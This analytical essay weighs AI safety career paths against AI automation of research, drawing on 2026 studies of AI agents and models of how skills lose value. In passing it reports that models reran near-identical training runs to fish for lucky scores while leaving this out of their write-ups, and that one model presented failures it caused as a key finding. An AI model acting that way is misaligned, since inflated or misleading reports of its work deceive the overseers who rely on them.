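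In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when data differ from what a model was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would review conference submissions.

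The agents did all the engineering, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Yet both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' early ideas were similar to the original researchers', but the agents dropped the most ambitious ones after small tests on little data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent. AI reviewers spotted many of the flaws the human reviewers later criticised, but they listed the fatal ones alongside minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents had trouble recognising which flaws meant they should start again.

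Two papers is a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. One reviewer, David Africa, is apparently the researcher who argued in March that AI would not replace this kind of judgement soon, but the other reviewer gave the lower score. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* acknowledges that members of the team are known for their position in the debate about AI improving itself. The team saw nearly all the same failures when it repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software.

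*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research organisation Epoch AI of whether AI models can invent a training method. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours on AI chips to devise one as good as a recent human method they had never seen. At equal training time, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's brought no real improvement.

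Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described this in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but barely mentioned it in its write-up. Someone had to read and understand the records to discover this. Newer models that had probably seen the human method during training still couldn't fully match it, so they had trouble both finding ideas and carrying them out. This is some evidence that technical execution is not yet as cheap as employers expect it to become.

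Epoch also tried to automate its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. The test covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

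In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested newer models in November, and again none met the employee standard. The models tended to stick with their first attempt and preferred their own work to better work by people. But Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, compared with 65% for its predecessor in October. The tasks and marking may have differed, so the rise is only a rough guide to progress. Epoch also drops tasks that AI has mastered, such as making basic charts, so its scores understate progress.

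At the end of 2026, research judgement is still scarce and AI does not supply it dependably. Employers seem to be right that AI will automate execution first, and work with clear instructions may be automated sooner than the two to five years they estimate. But scores are rising so quickly that it would be risky to assume human judgement will be just as scarce in 2031, when a student who starts a doctorate now would finish.

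### How long to train

A skill can lose value while someone is still learning it. The table shows how much of that value is left after a three-month fellowship and after a five-year doctorate. The last two columns give the skill's total earnings over the 30 years from the start of training, discounted at 5%, as a multiple of what it earns per year today.

| Yearly loss | Left after 3 months | Left after 5 years | Career value, 3 months' training | Career value, 5 years' training |
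|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 15.3 | 11.1 |
| 4% | 99% | 82% | 10.1 | 6.3 |
| 10% | 98% | 61% | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| 25% | 94% | 29% | 3.1 | 0.7 |

If skills lose 10% of their value each year, a skill that takes five years to learn is worth about half as much over a career as one that takes three months. If they lose 25% each year, it is worth less than a quarter as much.

The 29% and 61% figures apply if the price of the whole skill falls, as it would if AI made all coding cheap. If particular methods go out of date instead, a doctoral student keeps learning newer ones. If that learning is spread evenly over the five years, 57% of the value would remain at a loss of 25% a year, and 79% at a loss of 10% a year.

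Judgement, by contrast, may keep its value but takes years to develop, though nobody has measured how many. MATS's interviewees said that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. If they are right, three months is probably also too short for someone to become independent.

If judgement takes five years of supervised research to learn and then keeps its value, it is worth 11.1 times what it adds to yearly income. A technical skill that takes three months to learn and loses 10% of its value a year is worth 6.3 times what it adds. Judgement is therefore the better investment if it adds at least 57% as much to yearly income as the technical skill. If the technical skill loses 25% a year, judgement needs to add only 28% as much.

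These figures leave out the pay a student gives up. Five years of study costs someone who could earn $80,000 a year more in a job about $354,000 in today's money. Judgement would have to add about $32,000 a year to recover that. If judgement loses 10% of its value a year, it would have to be worth about $115,000 a year at today's prices, and few research jobs would pay that much for it.

A doctorate doesn't guarantee judgement, which depends more on years of practice and feedback than on the degree. A student who spends five years implementing a supervisor's ideas may mostly acquire the skills that lose value fastest. Someone who makes real decisions in a research job can develop judgement while earning a salary.

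People who want to reduce risks from AI may care more about when they can contribute than about lifetime income. If they think the chance to do useful research is shrinking by 20% a year, they should use a discount rate of 20% instead of 5%. Judgement that takes five years to develop is then worth 1.8 times its yearly value, while the technical skill that takes three months to learn and loses 10% of its value a year is worth 3.1 times. Judgement would have to be about 70% more valuable per year than the technical skill to be the better choice. Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 implies an even higher discount rate.

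### Should the field keep funding juniors?

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that the field should stop funding people mainly to implement things and invest heavily in senior researchers with good judgement. The note is about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. It divides the work into four kinds:

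- technical work with a clear specification, such as running an existing test on a new model
- open-ended technical work, such as designing a new test
- turning a vague worry into a precise question, such as defining deception by an AI system well enough to test for it
- deciding which lines of research matter

In March 2026, Africa expected AI to take over nearly all of the clearly specified work within 6 to 12 months. Africa also expected AI to help people brainstorm precise questions, but not to replace their judgement about questions and priorities within 18 months. As execution gets easier, a good choice of direction would produce more results. AI as Normal Technology makes a related point about bottlenecks. If execution takes 60% of a project's time and becomes a hundred times faster, the project still takes 41% as long as before.

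So far the forecast looks reasonable. Africa projected that by October AI would handle tasks that take a person 30 to 96 hours, with a middle estimate of 48. METR's November results imply about 40 hours. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment did all the engineering but failed on judgement. Africa also says that AI might be able to reproduce research taste through reasoning and search, and has low confidence in the advice to hire many people with good taste.

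Senior researchers start as juniors. MATS Research makes roughly this argument when it says the priority is to develop people who can work with growing independence and eventually mentor others. An organisation that hires only experienced researchers usually takes them from another organisation, so the field gains nobody. Each employer has reason to leave the training to someone else, as in Garicano and Rayo's model.

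Suppose, for illustration, that 300 people can supervise research and 8% of them leave each year, so the field needs 24 new supervisors a year to replace them. If one fellow in ten eventually becomes good enough to supervise, 240 fellows a year are enough to keep the number of supervisors steady, and about 950 a year would double it over five years, ignoring the time fellows need to gain experience. The field already trains around 2,000. It could therefore admit fewer people without running out of future supervisors, if those it admits get enough practice at making decisions. If AI takes away that practice, one in ten could become one in fifty, and even 2,000 fellows would produce only 40 supervisors a year.

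Much of the disagreement is about timing. If there is a constant 10% yearly risk that AI makes senior judgement unnecessary, a junior who starts now has a 61% chance of being needed as a senior in five years. With a 25% yearly risk, the chance is 29%. Africa's 18-month horizon leaves little time for a new junior to become a senior, so it favours people who are already good. Over five years or more, training juniors works like insurance, because it is useful in the case where AI fails to acquire good judgement and experienced people are still scarce.

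Africa's advice is sound for jobs that consist mainly of carrying out someone else's specification, but it would be a mistake to apply it to the training of junior researchers. The reviewers who caught Sol and Fable 5 inflating their results had to understand how training runs work, and people mostly learn that by running them. A junior post can include this kind of work without it being the post's main purpose. Africa would also keep funding open-ended technical research, where juniors have decisions to make.

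### Could displaced engineers fill the gaps?

An engineer who has lost a job because AI writes code would mainly be offering AI safety organisations the skill that is losing value. Senior engineers can also offer skill in using AI tools. MATS's interviewees found them much more effective with these tools than juniors, because they notice when AI-written code is badly designed and can tell the system how to fix it. Juniors often accept code that someone later has to rewrite.

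Security is probably the best match. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an analysis in which nearly half of the AI-company jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board required information-security skills, and few programmes train people for them. According to the review, AI's hacking abilities make future demand for these skills hard to predict.

Engineers who have run teams could also move into research management. AI safety has many people early in their careers and few experienced managers, and the review argues that a good research manager does not have to be a great researcher. These engineers could take over planning, staffing and deadlines, which would leave senior researchers more time for scientific decisions.

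AI companies also need senior engineers to build safety methods into their products without making the products worse in other ways. These jobs suit experienced developers, but the companies mostly fill them with their own staff, who already know the systems.

Leading research is a bigger step, because an engineer may know at once that a program will fail under heavy use but have no idea whether an experiment measures deception or a quirk of the prompt. Hiring through personal recommendations also works against people from outside the field, however experienced. A three-month fellowship would help with both problems. For the engineer in the earlier example, who could earn $126,000 elsewhere, it would cost about $31,500 in lost pay, a quarter of the cost of a year's retraining.

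A small number of engineers could make a large difference to the AI safety field. US companies hired about 126,000 fewer software engineers in the year to April 2026 than at the 2022 peak. One percent of that drop is 1,260 people, roughly the size of the whole AI safety field in 2025. The field is therefore too small to employ most engineers who need a new job.

### When people expect their skills to lose value

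People may give up on long training before its value falls. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months. Nearly all of them answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, so the share could be higher now.

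The survey measures what people expect, and some pessimistic respondents will stay. Worried mathematicians may also have been more likely to answer. Still, the respondents had already spent years on a demanding subject, and a change this large within months suggests that news about AI can affect career plans quickly. Africa expected AI to lag in mathematical theory by 6 to 12 months and saw this as a reason to fund mathematicians. OpenAI's October results make that gap look much smaller, if it still exists.

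AI safety could gain from this in the short run, because some mathematicians who leave academia may want to work on it. But the same fears could discourage students from spending years on any kind of research. If half as many people start research and judgement keeps its value, the shortage of supervisors will become noticeable only around 2031, and no one will be able to train replacements quickly.

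### What to do in each case

The table applies the three depreciation cases for software skills to people making decisions about AI safety careers. Judgement loses value only in the third case.

| | History repeats (about 4% a year) | Faster automation (about 10%) | Very fast automation (about 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | A doctorate is a reasonable choice | A doctorate only if it involves choosing and judging projects | A short route into research work |
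| Mid-career engineers | Research engineering, after some part-time study | Security, research management or computing infrastructure | A specific job that uses the skills they have now |
| Programmes | Technical training and a supervised project | Longer supervision and practice at checking AI's work | Short trials that lead directly to jobs |
| Funders | Fellowships and junior research posts | Supervisors' time, and junior posts with real decisions | Existing senior researchers and their computing, plus some training |

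Faster automation is the best single estimate for the next five years, so the middle column is a sensible starting point. A student can also decide each year whether to continue a doctorate. After two years at a 10% loss, technical skills still have 82% of their original value, and a student who leaves then for a good research job gives up much less than one who finishes a degree that is no longer worthwhile. Before starting, it helps to ask a prospective supervisor's current students who chooses their projects and who decides when to abandon one.

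If technical skills lose 10% of their value, contributing part-time to a safety project is a better choice for engineers than a long full-time course. It also gives someone in the field a reason to recommend them. If automation is very fast, even a fellowship is hard to justify unless it is likely to lead to a particular job.

Programmes have to choose between teaching people and screening them. Some of MATS's interviewees wanted four-week work trials, which could screen four to five times as many candidates but would produce less research. These trials make most sense if automation is very fast and the field needs capable people immediately. If automation is slower, fellows need longer projects in which they pick the question, let AI do much of the coding and then defend the result to someone who knows the subject. Interviewees also wanted mentors to write standard evaluations covering research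 taste, speed, communication and independence. Such evaluations require few resources and would be useful however quickly skills lose value.

Funders have good reason to pay for supervisors' time in all three cases, because a shortage of supervision limits what everyone else can do. They should also keep paying for some junior posts even if they expect very fast automation, because if that forecast is wrong, they can provide more computing within weeks, but nobody can produce a researcher with five years' experience that quickly.
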